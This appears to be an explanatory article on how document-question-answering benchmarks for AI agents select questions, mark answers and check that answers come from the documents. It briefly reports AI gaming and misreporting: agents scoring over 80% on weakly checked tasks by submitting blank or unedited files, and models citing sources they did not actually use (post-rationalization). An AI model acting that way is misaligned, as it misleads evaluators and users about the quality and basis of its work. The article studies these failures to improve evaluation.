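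The difference is smaller if the agent misses some of the easy questions, as real agents do. In March 2026, agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 47% on OfficeQA Pro when they worked from parsed text. They averaged 57% on 30 questions drawn at random from the full set. The formula gives an estimate of about 70% for the share of easy questions they solved, but 30 questions are too few for the estimate to be precise. An agent may also solve a question on one attempt and miss it on another.

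A common objection to this kind of filtering is that it is unfair to the models used to do it. Databricks included a question in OfficeQA Pro only if at least one of its two reference agents had failed it, so the two agents' average score on those questions in that run could not exceed 50%. Other agents have no such limit. The reference agents would probably do somewhat better on a second attempt, since some of their failures were bad luck, but the questions would still have been chosen partly for those agents' weaknesses.

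The choice of filter models does not seem to have determined the ranking in OfficeQA Pro. The filter included no Google model, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest of the three newer models in March 2026, with 29% on parsed text. The successors of the two filter models scored 54% and 56%.

The result in AGORA fits the objection better. Guo and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used for this filtering, then came first with 59.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 54.7%. To test for bias, the researchers gave a sample of 102 discarded questions to the two strongest models not used for filtering. Gemini solved 92.2% and GLM-5.1 solved 95.1%, compared with 59.4% and 50.0% on the benchmark itself.

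The audit shows that most of the discarded questions were easy for strong models in general. This rules out the most serious form of the objection, that the filter mainly removed questions only the panel could solve. There could still be a smaller bias, because the panel models had by definition solved every discarded question, so each lost slightly more from the removal than Gemini did.

How much this matters depends on how many questions were removed. Gemini answered 17 more questions correctly than GPT-5.5 on the final benchmark. If the builders put 100 discarded questions back, GPT-5.5 would gain 100 correct answers and Gemini about 92, which would cut the lead to 9. The two would tie if about 220 were put back. This calculation probably overstates GPT-5.5's gain, because it counts the attempts that got the questions discarded, and GPT-5.5 might fail some of them on a second try. A fairer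 audit would give the discarded questions to the panel models again and compare their new scores with Gemini's and GLM-5.1's.

The panel filter removed no questions in health, law or technology, and in those fields combined GPT-5.5 beat Gemini by 74 correct answers to 67, out of 124. In the five fields where the filter did remove questions, Gemini won by 148 to 124, out of 238. We would expect this pattern if the filter had lowered GPT-5.5's score. But business questions account for 17 of the 24 answers in Gemini's lead, so the cause may be specific to that field. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also on the panel, and it did better in the filtered fields than in the others. Some bias against the panel models is possible, but the published results are not enough to measure it.

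Builders may soon target current models' weaknesses as early as the question-writing stage. *SynthCorp* proposes using patterns in agents' failures to guide the generation of new tasks. That would keep a benchmark difficult, but the test would be aimed at the weak points of the models whose failures guided it.

### Choosing questions by difficulty and discrimination

MADQA kept all 2,250 questions but selected 500 of them for its main test to reduce the cost of running it. The selection used Classical Test Theory, a set of statistical methods that exam designers developed to judge questions by how people answer them. In place of people, MADQA used 16 models of varying strength and calculated two numbers for each question.

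The first number is *difficulty*, the average score of the 16 models on the question, so a low value means a hard question. The other is *discrimination*, the correlation between a model's result on the question and its total score on all the other questions. It is high when strong models get the question right and weak ones get it wrong. A value near zero means that the question does little to distinguish strong models from weak ones. A negative value means that weak models do better on it than strong ones, which is often a sign of a wrong gold answer or misleading wording.

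The builders first reserved 100 places in the test for very hard questions, regardless of how well those questions separated stronger models from weaker ones. They sorted the other questions into nine bands of difficulty and filled the remaining 400 places with the questions from each band that best separated the models. They put another 200 questions in a development set and released the remaining 1,550 for training. Models rank in much the same order on the test as on the full benchmark, with a rank correlation above 0.85, where 1 means an identical order.

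A test chosen this way distinguishes well between models, at least those similar to the 16 the builders used. It is less suited to estimating how often a model would be right on an ordinary mix of questions, because it has a larger share of hard questions than the full set.

The 100 hard questions are meant to leave room for improvement as models get better. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* describes them as questions that no current model can solve, but its selection rule accepts any question that at most 10% of the models solved, so one of the 16 models may have answered correctly. The builders also seem to have marked the answers at this stage with a strict text-matching score. They later dropped that score for the main results because people judged that 35% of the answers it had marked as zero were correct. Some of the 100 questions may therefore have looked unsolved only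 because a model phrased the right answer differently.

Current models can answer some of the 100 questions in the reserve. An agent that failed all 100 could score at most 80% on the test. In March 2026, the best agent, running on Gemini 3 Pro, scored 82.2%, so it must have solved at least roughly 11 of them. The questions appear to be sound, since people who received the right pages answered 99.4% of the whole test correctly.

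## How is an answer marked right or wrong?

Every benchmark score depends on a rule for comparing the agent's answer with the gold answer. In AGORA, OfficeQA Pro and OfficeQA Pro V2, a fixed program applies the rule, so the same answer always gets the same mark. MADQA accepts different wordings, so it needs a language model to judge many of its answers. The choice of rule can change scores a great deal. When models answer OfficeQA Pro's questions without documents, allowing a 5% error instead of none raises their scores from under 3% to around 20%.

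### Exact match

Each AGORA question has one number as its answer and specifies the format. The agent writes its number between two answer tags. A program then normalizes the number, removing superficial formatting differences so that "1,250" matches "1250", and compares it with the gold answer. Guo and colleagues chose single numbers to avoid the cost and inconsistency of human or model judges.

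The program also counts an attempt as wrong if it ends without a valid answer tag, so an agent that runs out of time scores the same as one that gives a wrong figure. Unfinished attempts can make up most of those marked wrong. In a March 2026 test with web search but no documents, Claude Opus 4.6 answered only 3% of *OfficeQA Pro* questions correctly. In about 80% of cases, it used up its output tokens before answering.

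About 99% of OfficeQA Pro's answers are numbers. Its scoring program normalizes punctuation, mathematical symbols and common abbreviations, and it uses a looser text comparison for answers in words. If an answer combines words and numbers, both parts have to match. Too much normalization can make different answers count as equal, so the chip maker NVIDIA, in its documentation for developers of such programs, warns against open-ended lists of synonyms. For example, a program that treated "federal debt" and "public debt" as synonyms could accept an answer about the wrong quantity.

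The program checks only the final answer, so the question has to specify every choice that could change it. One OfficeQA Pro question asks for the slope and intercept of a regression line, in that order, in square brackets and rounded to the nearest thousandth. Databricks kept exact matching for V2, where the forecasting question specifies the starting value and the permitted range of a smoothing parameter. Real requests are rarely this precise, but without these details two competent analysts could give different answers.

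Exact matching can also reject an answer that a colleague would accept. When Databricks tested human annotators, one answer counted as a mistake was 19.519 trillion. The question asked for millions, and the correct answer was 19,519,306 million. The two figures agree to five digits.

Exact matching is not very strict when the answer is easy to guess. For example, one OfficeQA Pro question asks how many local peaks a line chart has. The answer is a whole number, probably a small one, so a guess has a fair chance of being right, whereas a guess at an eight-digit spending total has almost none.

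### How much error to allow

Databricks also reports OfficeQA Pro scores with some error allowed. If *y* is the gold answer and *ŷ* the agent's answer, the relative error in per cent is

|(*ŷ* − *y*) / *y*| × 100.

The program accepts an answer if this error is within the chosen tolerance. Suppose the gold answer is 543 million. The first two rows below follow the paper's example, and the other two extend it to the larger tolerances that Databricks reports.

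| Agent's answer | Relative error | Tolerances at which it counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 543 million | 0% | 0.0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% |
| 543.1 million | 0.018% | 0.1%, 1%, 5% |
| 540 million | 0.55% | 1%, 5% |
| 520 million | 4.2% | 5% |

The headline scores use the 0.0% tolerance, which has to mean exactly zero, since an error of 0.018% would otherwise round down to 0.0%.

The tolerance changes which ability the test measures. In March 2026, Databricks gave the questions to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with no documents or tools. At zero tolerance they scored between 0.75% and 2.26%, or one to three questions out of 133. At 5% tolerance they scored 17–24%, or roughly 23 to 32 questions, because they could often estimate a figure from related facts they remembered, and close estimates now counted as correct.

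A tolerance of 5% is too generous for a test of grounded reasoning, because a model can earn up to a quarter of the marks without opening a file. Even a 1% tolerance can hide a serious mistake. On a question about a federal debt ratio, models used figures from a different government office and applied the wrong definition of debt, but their answers were only about 0.5% off, so a 1% tolerance would count them as correct.

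Zero tolerance can also fail an agent that finds every document and chooses the right formula but rounds too early or takes a slightly different inflation index from the web. It therefore helps to report scores at several tolerances. If a score rises sharply between 0.0% and 0.1%, many of the wrong answers were probably near misses. If it rises only at 5%, the gain could come mostly from estimates.

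A relative tolerance also gives odd results for some kinds of numbers. A 5% tolerance would accept 1900 when the correct year is 1977. For a count below 20, it would accept only the exact answer, because an error of one is already more than 5%. If the gold answer is zero, the formula doesn't work, because it divides by the gold answer.

### A language model as judge

MADQA's answers include names, phrases and lists, which agents can word in many ways. MADQA first tried ANLS\*, a score based on how many characters must change to turn the agent's answer into the gold answer. Similar strings get partial credit, and strings that are less than half alike get zero. This works badly when similar strings have different meanings or different strings have the same meaning. If the gold answer is "$42.5 million", the wrong answer "$47.5 million" scores about 92%, while the correct answer "42,500,000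 dollars" scores zero.

Adding alternative gold answers did not fix this, and 35% of the zeros went to correct answers, so the builders replaced ANLS\* with an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer matches the gold answer in meaning. The switch probably affected the ranking as well as the scores. By ANLS\*, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6V was well ahead of GPT-5 Mini, at 0.616 to 0.550. On the main test of March 2026, which used the judge, GPT-5 Mini was slightly ahead, at 66.9% to 66.1%. The first comparison seems to cover the full question set and the second covers only the 500 test questions, so the change in marking may not explain the whole reversal.

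*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* describes marking in two steps. First, a program accepts answers that exactly match a gold answer, which about half do. Gemini 2.5 Flash then marks the rest, using the question, the agent's answer and all accepted versions of the gold answer. It checks in turn whether the agent refused to answer, whether the content matches, whether there is a critical error such as "50" for "$50 million", and whether the format and length are suitable. It then gives a mark of 1, 0.5 or 0.

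The judge's instructions penalize style, although the paper says this scoring rewards grounded answers, "not stylistic choices like formatting or verbosity". A correct list gets half a mark if the agent writes it as one comma-separated string, and a correct answer in a full paragraph gets zero. That may suit a company that wants to feed the answers into other software, but it means a MADQA score partly measures whether an agent gives short answers in the required form.

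The builders checked the judge by comparing its marks with people's. They reviewed 100 varied answers at a time, looked for patterns in the disagreements and revised its instructions, which raised agreement from 82% to 90% on answers set aside for testing. But raw agreement can be misleading, because two markers who each accept 80% of answers at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

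Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the example, markers who agreed on 90% of answers would have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

MADQA measures agreement between its judge and people with a quadratic-weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between 1 and 0 four times as much as one between 1 and 0.5. The kappa was 0.88, so the weighted disagreement was 12% of what chance would produce. The builders left out exact matches, where automatic agreement would have inflated the figure. This is good evidence that the judge applies the builders' standard much as a person would, though it can't show whether the standard is sensible.

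### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even a good judge makes some mistakes, and they don't simply cancel out. Two rates describe them. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge's accepted answers are therefore a mixture of correct answers it recognized and wrong ones it let through:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

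Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge accepts 40% of an agent's answers and has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. The corrected score is (0.40 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.85, or about 35.3%. To check, suppose 353 of 1,000 answers are correct. The judge accepts about 335 of them and about 65 of the 647 wrong ones, which makes 400, or 40%.

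For this method, MADQA cites *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The paper takes its formula from a 1978 method for correcting the results of imperfect diagnostic tests. The formula requires the judge to do better than chance, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

Lee and colleagues also show that the direction of the error depends on how good the agent is. The judge accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones, so the raw score is too high for a weak agent, which gives many wrong answers, and too low for a strong one. This makes the gap between weak and strong agents look smaller than it is. With the judge in the example, the two effects balance at a true score of about 67%, and an agent that was really right 90% of the time would score 86.5%.

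The correction is small in MADQA. Its builders measured a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 100% on a sample of 200 answers, so the formula divides the raw score by 0.98. The 82.2% reported for Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026 corresponds to a raw score of about 80.6%.

The perfect specificity is uncertain. If 60 of the 200 answers were wrong, a judge that accepts up to about 5% of wrong answers could still have rejected all 60. At that rate, Gemini 3 Pro's corrected score would fall by only about one point, but GPT-4.1 Nano's would fall from 19.5% to about 15%, because most of its answers are wrong. The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues provide allows for this uncertainty, as do MADQA's intervals. Lee and colleagues' main formula is for marks of right or wrong, but MADQA also gives half marks.

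The correction is less safe for comparing two models, because a judge may mark one model's answers more accurately than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined what happens when evaluators measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every model. It tested two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on an exam-style benchmark called MMLU-Pro. With Mistral Large as the judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the biology questions was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers but 0.38 for Qwen's. Using shared error rates on biology questions could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value.

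MADQA's judge is far better than that, so a reversal on this scale is unlikely. But the top scores are close, and the builders report only one pair of error rates for all the systems. Gemini 3 Pro led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 82.2% to 80.6%. If the judge's sensitivity were 98% for Gemini's answers but 96% for Claude's, the correction would raise Claude to about 82.3% and erase the lead. The judge is also a Gemini model, and the builders had rejected model-written questions because such questions might favour similar models. The judge is given the gold answer, which leaves little room for favouritism, but measuring its error rates separately for each leading model would show whether they differ.

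This would require more human marking, and people could use that effort to mark the agents' answers directly instead. Lee and colleagues compared the two uses with the same number of human marks. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies, direct human marking gave more precise results than any of the seven judges they tested. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the corrected judge was more precise. Checking a short answer against a gold answer is much easier than choosing between two replies, so MADQA is well suited to using a judge.

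### Marking longer work

Because summaries and reports have no single gold answer, evaluators can grade them with a rubric, which is a list of criteria with marks for each. For a report on Minnesota's permit fees, a rubric might give marks for stating the right six-year total, explaining which costs the builders leave out, and noting that some cities did not report. An expert or an LLM judge marks each criterion, and the score is the share of the available marks that the answer earns.

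A rubric gives credit for partly correct work, but it requires the judge to make more decisions, any of which can be wrong. To calibrate the judge as MADQA did, experts would have to mark a sample of reports on every criterion. Even if they agreed with the judge, the criteria could still be the wrong ones. For example, a report could satisfy all three points above and still mislead its reader about who is right.

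Agents can also exploit a poor rubric. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, describes tasks in which an agent could submit a blank template or the unedited original file and still score over 80%. The checks were too weak, and some only tested whether a file existed. In other cases, correct work lost marks because the reference files contained mistakes. Evaluators can easily catch the first problem by marking a blank submission before they test any agents.

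GDPval, the test of professional tasks, uses human experts to grade answers. *OfficeQA Pro* calls this onerous and presents its own automatic marking as an advantage. It clearly is one for repeated testing, since a developer can rerun the program after every change to an agent at almost no cost. But the saving comes from excluding questions that call for a summary of a dispute, a judgement about which source to trust, or a recommendation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that AGORA does not measure the quality of such open-ended work.

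Single-number marking also hides how close an agent came. In one AGORA question, the correct growth rate is 51%, and some models answered 151%. Some read the wrong part of the table, while others reported the whole growth factor as a percentage instead of subtracting 1 first. The second mistake is much easier to fix, but both get zero. MADQA's half marks don't help here because they are given only for correct content in a poor form. AGORA's builders already have a reasoning path and checking code for each question, so they could ask agents to report intermediate figures and mark those by program too.

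## How can a test check that the answer came from the documents?

A benchmark that only compares answers with gold answers can't show whether an agent read a figure in the documents or remembered it. To check grounding, a test has to examine separately whether the answer is correct, whether the cited source supports it, and whether the agent used that source. Each can be true while another is false. The table shows this for a simple question, "How much excess revenue from permit fees did Minnesota cities collect in 2019?" The gold answer is $42.5 million, from the home builders' 2019 report. The last row assumes a hypothetical early draft with a different figure.

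| What the agent does | Answer correct? | Cited source supports it? | Source used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads $42.5 million in the 2019 report and cites it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remembers $42.5 million from the news and cites the 2019 report unopened | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remembers $42.5 million and cites the 2018 report unopened | Yes | No | No |
| Misreads the 2019 report as $47.5 million and cites it | No | No | Yes |
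| Reads $40 million in an early draft and cites the draft | No | Yes | Yes |

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. The citation in the second row is correct but unfaithful, because the model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees. They call this post-rationalization.

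A reader can't tell the first two cases apart by looking up the citation, because it leads to the right figure in both. The difference matters when the documents change. If the builders corrected the 2019 figure, the agent in the first row would report the new number, while the agent in the second would repeat the old one and cite a report that now contradicts it.

### Ruling out memory in advance

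A closed-book test estimates how many questions a model can answer without the documents. In March 2026, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* reported a test in which six models saw only the text of MADQA's questions. They answered 11.2% correctly on average, ranging from 9.1% for Claude Haiku to 15.2% for GPT-5. The benchmark's builders attribute about 3 points of that average to chance, on questions with only two possible answers, and the other 8 to memory. Those 8 points probably include some educated guesses, because the builders had no separate category for answers inferred from the question's wording.

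The paper concludes that when a model scores over 80% with the documents, the 70 or more points it gains are "genuine comprehension". That figure is too high for some models, such as GPT-5, which scored 77.7% as an agent, 62.5 points above its guessing rate. Subtracting the guessing rate also assumes that background knowledge doesn't help an agent more once it has found part of the evidence.

*AWM* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a closed-book test is enough. It tested answers to 500 questions about long documents, using notes taken by a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The number of correct answers rose from 14 without notes to 181 with them, but in 77 of those 181 cases the notes lacked the necessary evidence. Most of the 77 probably came from combining incomplete notes with background knowledge or a guess. A closed-book test would miss these answers because the model can't produce them from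 the question alone.

A closed-book test measures whether a model can answer without the documents. It can also overstate how often an agent answers from memory, since an agent that remembers an answer may still look it up.

Invented facts, like those in CorporateBench, give tighter control over whether a model can answer from memory. However, a score on invented documents doesn't show how much memory would have helped on real ones. Some researchers have tried to measure this by comparing a fictional test with a different factual one, but a gap in scores may only mean that one test is harder.

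*MemoReason* (2026) avoids this problem by making factual and fictitious documents from the same annotated templates. Both versions have the same structure and require the same reasoning, so a higher score on the factual version is much better evidence that memory helped.

Builders also have to control access to other sources. Guo and colleagues ran AGORA's agents in an isolated environment with no internet connection, so the agents could not look up an answer online. Cutting off the internet isn't possible for the OfficeQA Pro questions that need a value from the web.

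### Comparing cited pages with the evidence set

MADQA asks agents to name the pages that support their answers, and a program compares these with the evidence set. If *E* is the evidence set and *C* the set of cited pages, then

precision = |*E* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|

recall = |*E* ∩ *C*| / |*E*|

Page F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of cited pages that are needed, and recall is the share of needed pages that the agent cited. F1 is high only if both are high. Doc F1 uses the same formula but counts documents instead of pages.

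Suppose a question needs page 12 of document A and page 3 of document B.

| Cited pages | Precision | Recall | Page F1 | Doc F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A12 and B3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A12 and B7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A12 only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A12, B3 and eight other pages of A and B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

In the second row, the agent found both documents but cited the wrong page of one. Page F1 falls to 0.5 while Doc F1 stays at 1. MADQA uses this gap to detect agents that find the right file but not the right page. Page F1 also discourages guessing. If an agent is sure of A12, citing a second page raises its expected Page F1 only if that page has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

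The MADQA results from March 2026 show large differences in this gap.

| System | Accuracy | Page F1 | Doc F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, agent with keyword search | 82.2% | 78.5% | 90.2% | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, agent with keyword search | 80.6% | 79.1% | 93.0% | 13.9 |
| GPT-5, agent with keyword search | 77.7% | 74.2% | 86.5% | 12.3 |
| Claude Agent with Semtools | 72.6% | 51.1% | 89.5% | 38.4 |
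| Gemini 3 Pro with Google's File Search | 78.6% | 70.1% | 94.2% | 24.1 |
| GPT-5 with OpenAI's File Search | 49.6% | 29.3% | 66.6% | 37.3 |

The two File Search products are managed services, in which the provider's software handles the retrieval. Gemini's service had the highest Doc F1 of any system, but its page citations were less accurate than the Gemini agent's. The paper concludes that agents are better at citing pages.

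The Claude agent with Semtools doesn't fit that conclusion, since its gap is even larger than that of GPT-5 with File Search. Its tools convert PDFs to text before searching them, which may obscure page breaks. The keyword-search agents look at images of individual pages, so they can track page numbers more easily. Page F1 may therefore partly measure whether the tools preserve page numbers.

MADQA scores answers and citations separately, so an agent gets full credit for a correct answer with a poor citation. The published averages still give an upper limit on the citation quality of correct answers. Even if every wrong answer from the Semtools agent had a Page F1 of zero, its correct answers would average at most about 70% (its overall Page F1 of 51.1 divided by its accuracy of 72.6). The limit for GPT-5 with File Search is about 59%. Many of the two agents' correct answers therefore had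 citations that didn't fully match the evidence set.

Page-level checking also can't detect an error within a page. An agent that takes the figure for the wrong city from the right table gets a perfect Page F1. A correct page number doesn't prove that the agent read the page, because the agent may have cited it from a search result without reading further.

### Checking each claim against its source

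A report may contain dozens of claims with different sources, so researchers check its sentences one at a time. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) defined a formal standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Under AIS, a statement *s* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

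AIS allows some calculation. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968 supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, even though the passage doesn't state his age. Checkers must also understand each sentence in context, because they can't check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to.

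By design, AIS does not measure whether the source is true. An answer based on an outdated Treasury table can pass because its figure matches the table. A benchmark that requires the latest figure must also check that the answer is correct.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automates a similar test using an entailment model, which decides whether one text implies another. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their cited passages taken together. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that belong to a supported sentence and aren't irrelevant. A citation counts as irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone but the other citations together can.

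These measures have the same names as the page-level ones but don't need an evidence set, because the checker reads whatever the system cites. Gao and colleagues found that the automatic decisions matched people's 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. On a set of open-ended questions from Reddit, about half of the answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support.

Their experiments also show that answers can be similarly accurate but differ widely in how well their citations support them. On one set of factual questions, ChatGPT's answers contained 40.4% of the expected short answers when it had five retrieved passages, and 38.3% when it answered from memory and software then added the best-matching passage to each sentence as a citation. Citation recall was 73.6% with the retrieved passages but only 26.7% with the citations added afterwards. A system can also get nearly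 perfect citation scores by copying and citing a passage that doesn't answer the question.

A more recent benchmark, FACTS Grounding v2, is stricter and fails a whole response if one claim that needs support doesn't have it (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). The model gets a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that needs a long response. Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, mark each response, and the benchmark averages their scores. The judges also reject evasive responses. For example, if someone asks why revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is grounded but doesn't say what the challenges were.

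Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 responses that people had already rated. The published rates imply that 252 of these were grounded and 68 were not. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of the 68 ungrounded responses and wrongly rejected 42 grounded ones. GPT-5 caught 46 but wrongly rejected 69. Their verdicts matched the human ratings 76% and 72% of the time, respectively, below the 79% a judge would get by accepting every response. The builders chose the judges on a measure that gives equal weight to the grounded and ungrounded groups, which is sensible because a judge that accepts everything would catch no ungrounded responses.

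These errors narrow the range of scores. If the judges' error rates were the same for every model, a model would score about 78% if all its responses were grounded and about 42% if none were. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, close to this maximum, but OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored 36.2% and 29.3%, below this minimum. Either the judges' error rates differ between models, or these two gave many evasive responses. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a model invents things, although large differences between models are probably real.

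### Audits of research agents

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) audited agents that search the web and write reports with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, they gave 14 models 130 research questions and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were relevant. But the share of claims supported by the cited page ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

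A reader who only clicks on a link and glances at the page would miss most of these failures. But some may come from how the software matched claims with sources. When a citation follows several uncited sentences, the software applies it to all of them, so a source can be marked as failing to support a sentence the agent didn't cite it for. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions.

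Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls the agents could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to information overload. Another possible reason is that longer searches lead agents to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Comparing how well agents support the same claims at each limit would help separate the two explanations.

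Other audits give very different figures. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, 2025) found citation accuracy of 40–80% across several systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that another benchmark put OpenAI's Deep Research at 78% and Claude with search at 94%. The audits use different questions, judges and ways of dividing a report into claims, so their percentages aren't comparable. The audits also concern the open web. An agent working with a fixed collection can't cite a dead link, but it can still cite a relevant page that doesn't contain the claim.

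An answer can fail a support check even if the agent didn't invent anything. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies research systems in which several agents pass information to one another. For each sentence an agent writes, an LLM judge looks for supporting text in the material that the agent received. If there isn't enough support, the sentence is a hallucination. If there is, the judge checks whether the supporting text had citations and whether the agent carried them over. This can reveal three other errors: relying on uncited material, leaving out the citation and giving an incomplete one.

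In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Separating the two helps developers choose between better record-keeping, which addresses lost citations, and better writing or checking, which addresses invented claims. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and giving it original excerpts instead of researchers' notes raised citation recall by five points.

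Hirsch and colleagues tested their judge on 50 sentences from AI-Q. The judge chose the same category as people for 76% of them, with a kappa of 0.62. Two people working independently had a kappa of 0.71, so some of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task. Fifty sentences are too few to show how reliable the judge is on each type of error.

### Reading the agent's trace

A support check covers only the finished answer. To find out whether the agent used the source, evaluators can examine the agent's trace, which is the record of its searches, commands and results.

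Guo and colleagues inspected the 413 correct AGORA runs by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in June 2026. They looked for agents that had read the answer directly or reached it without the intended reasoning, and found none. They also scanned the commands from all 724 runs by these models, including failed ones. In a few cases an agent searched its whole environment, but none of the correct answers came from a run in which the agent opened a file containing gold answers or another model's results.

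The correct runs also took many tool calls, with a median of 12 for GPT-5.5 and 34 for Gemini. Only two of GPT-5.5's 198 correct runs, and none of Gemini's, took five calls or fewer. This makes it unlikely that the models simply recalled the answers, though an agent could remember a figure and still search for a page to cite.

Some traces give much stronger evidence than others that an answer came from the documents. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote a program to read a table, keep track of its headings, exclude incomplete years and calculate a growth rate. If the answer comes directly from such a program, the trace shows how it was calculated from the figures in the file. If the model instead reads a page and then writes a number, there is more doubt, because the trace doesn't show how the model chose the number. Evaluators could report separately how many correct answers have traces that show the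 whole calculation, starting from the files.

Guo and colleagues also argue that a general shortcut is unlikely because there were 56 questions that no model solved. This is reasonable evidence against a shortcut that works on every question, but it doesn't rule out one that works on a few. The audit also covered only two of the eight models.

### Changing a source to see whether the answer follows

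The most direct test is to change a fact in a document, ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes with it. *FIDES* (2026) points out that a wrong answer could mean either that the search failed or that the model ignored what the search found. Giving the model the altered passage directly rules out a failed search.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a careful version of this check for a system that stores documents in small additions to a model. The researchers make two copies of a passage that differ only in one invented name, number or date, and ask the same question about both. If each answer matches its copy, the passage must have determined the answer, because the model couldn't have learned either invented value in training. In a separate test, they contradict a fact the model learned in training and count how often the system gives the new value and how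 often the old one.

If a test changes a well-known fact in a document, the conflict with what the agent already knows is clear, but the test can penalize sensible behaviour. A good agent that reads that the capital of France is Tokyo might say that the document is probably wrong. Changing a less familiar figure, such as a city's permit revenue, is a better test because the agent has little reason to reject the altered value.

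Evaluators should also make changes to the evidence that should not affect the answer. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) paraphrased evidence, added irrelevant facts, deleted passages and altered values. Its agent handled paraphrases correctly 92.21% of the time. In one example, a passage named a museum's founder and another gave her birthplace. After the researchers removed the second passage, the agent correctly replied that the evidence didn't give her birthplace. An agent that still named the city would have been relying on something other than the evidence it was given.

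A related experiment tests whether the citation, rather than the answer, follows the evidence. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five passages and asked it to cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence and asked again, with the original source still available.

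In one case, the model said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 145 of 1,123 citations (about one in eight) switched in this way.

The study also shows why such tests need a control. In another version, the researchers added the words to passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Because they chose only cited passages, the citation rate without the added words was 100%. With the words it was 79–90%, which would look like a huge effect without that comparison.

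Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better than the original model. The researchers turned off the agents' own searching so that all the models would see the same passages. Most of the agents' results were within a few points of the original model's, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. The result suggests that rewarding correct answers doesn't by itself teach a model to cite what it used.

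Khan and Bhuyan build on an experiment by Wallat and colleagues, who found that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. Wallat's study used a different, much larger model and counted only cases in which the added words reappeared in the answer, so we can't tell from the two percentages whether models have improved.

Khan and Bhuyan's experiment shows that matching words can attract a citation, which is a good reason to distrust citations as a record of what the model used. It doesn't show where each original answer came from. The model may have used the Ledger article the first time and been misled by the planted words the second time, so Khan and Bhuyan go too far when they say that a citation that moves was never evidence of the answer's source.

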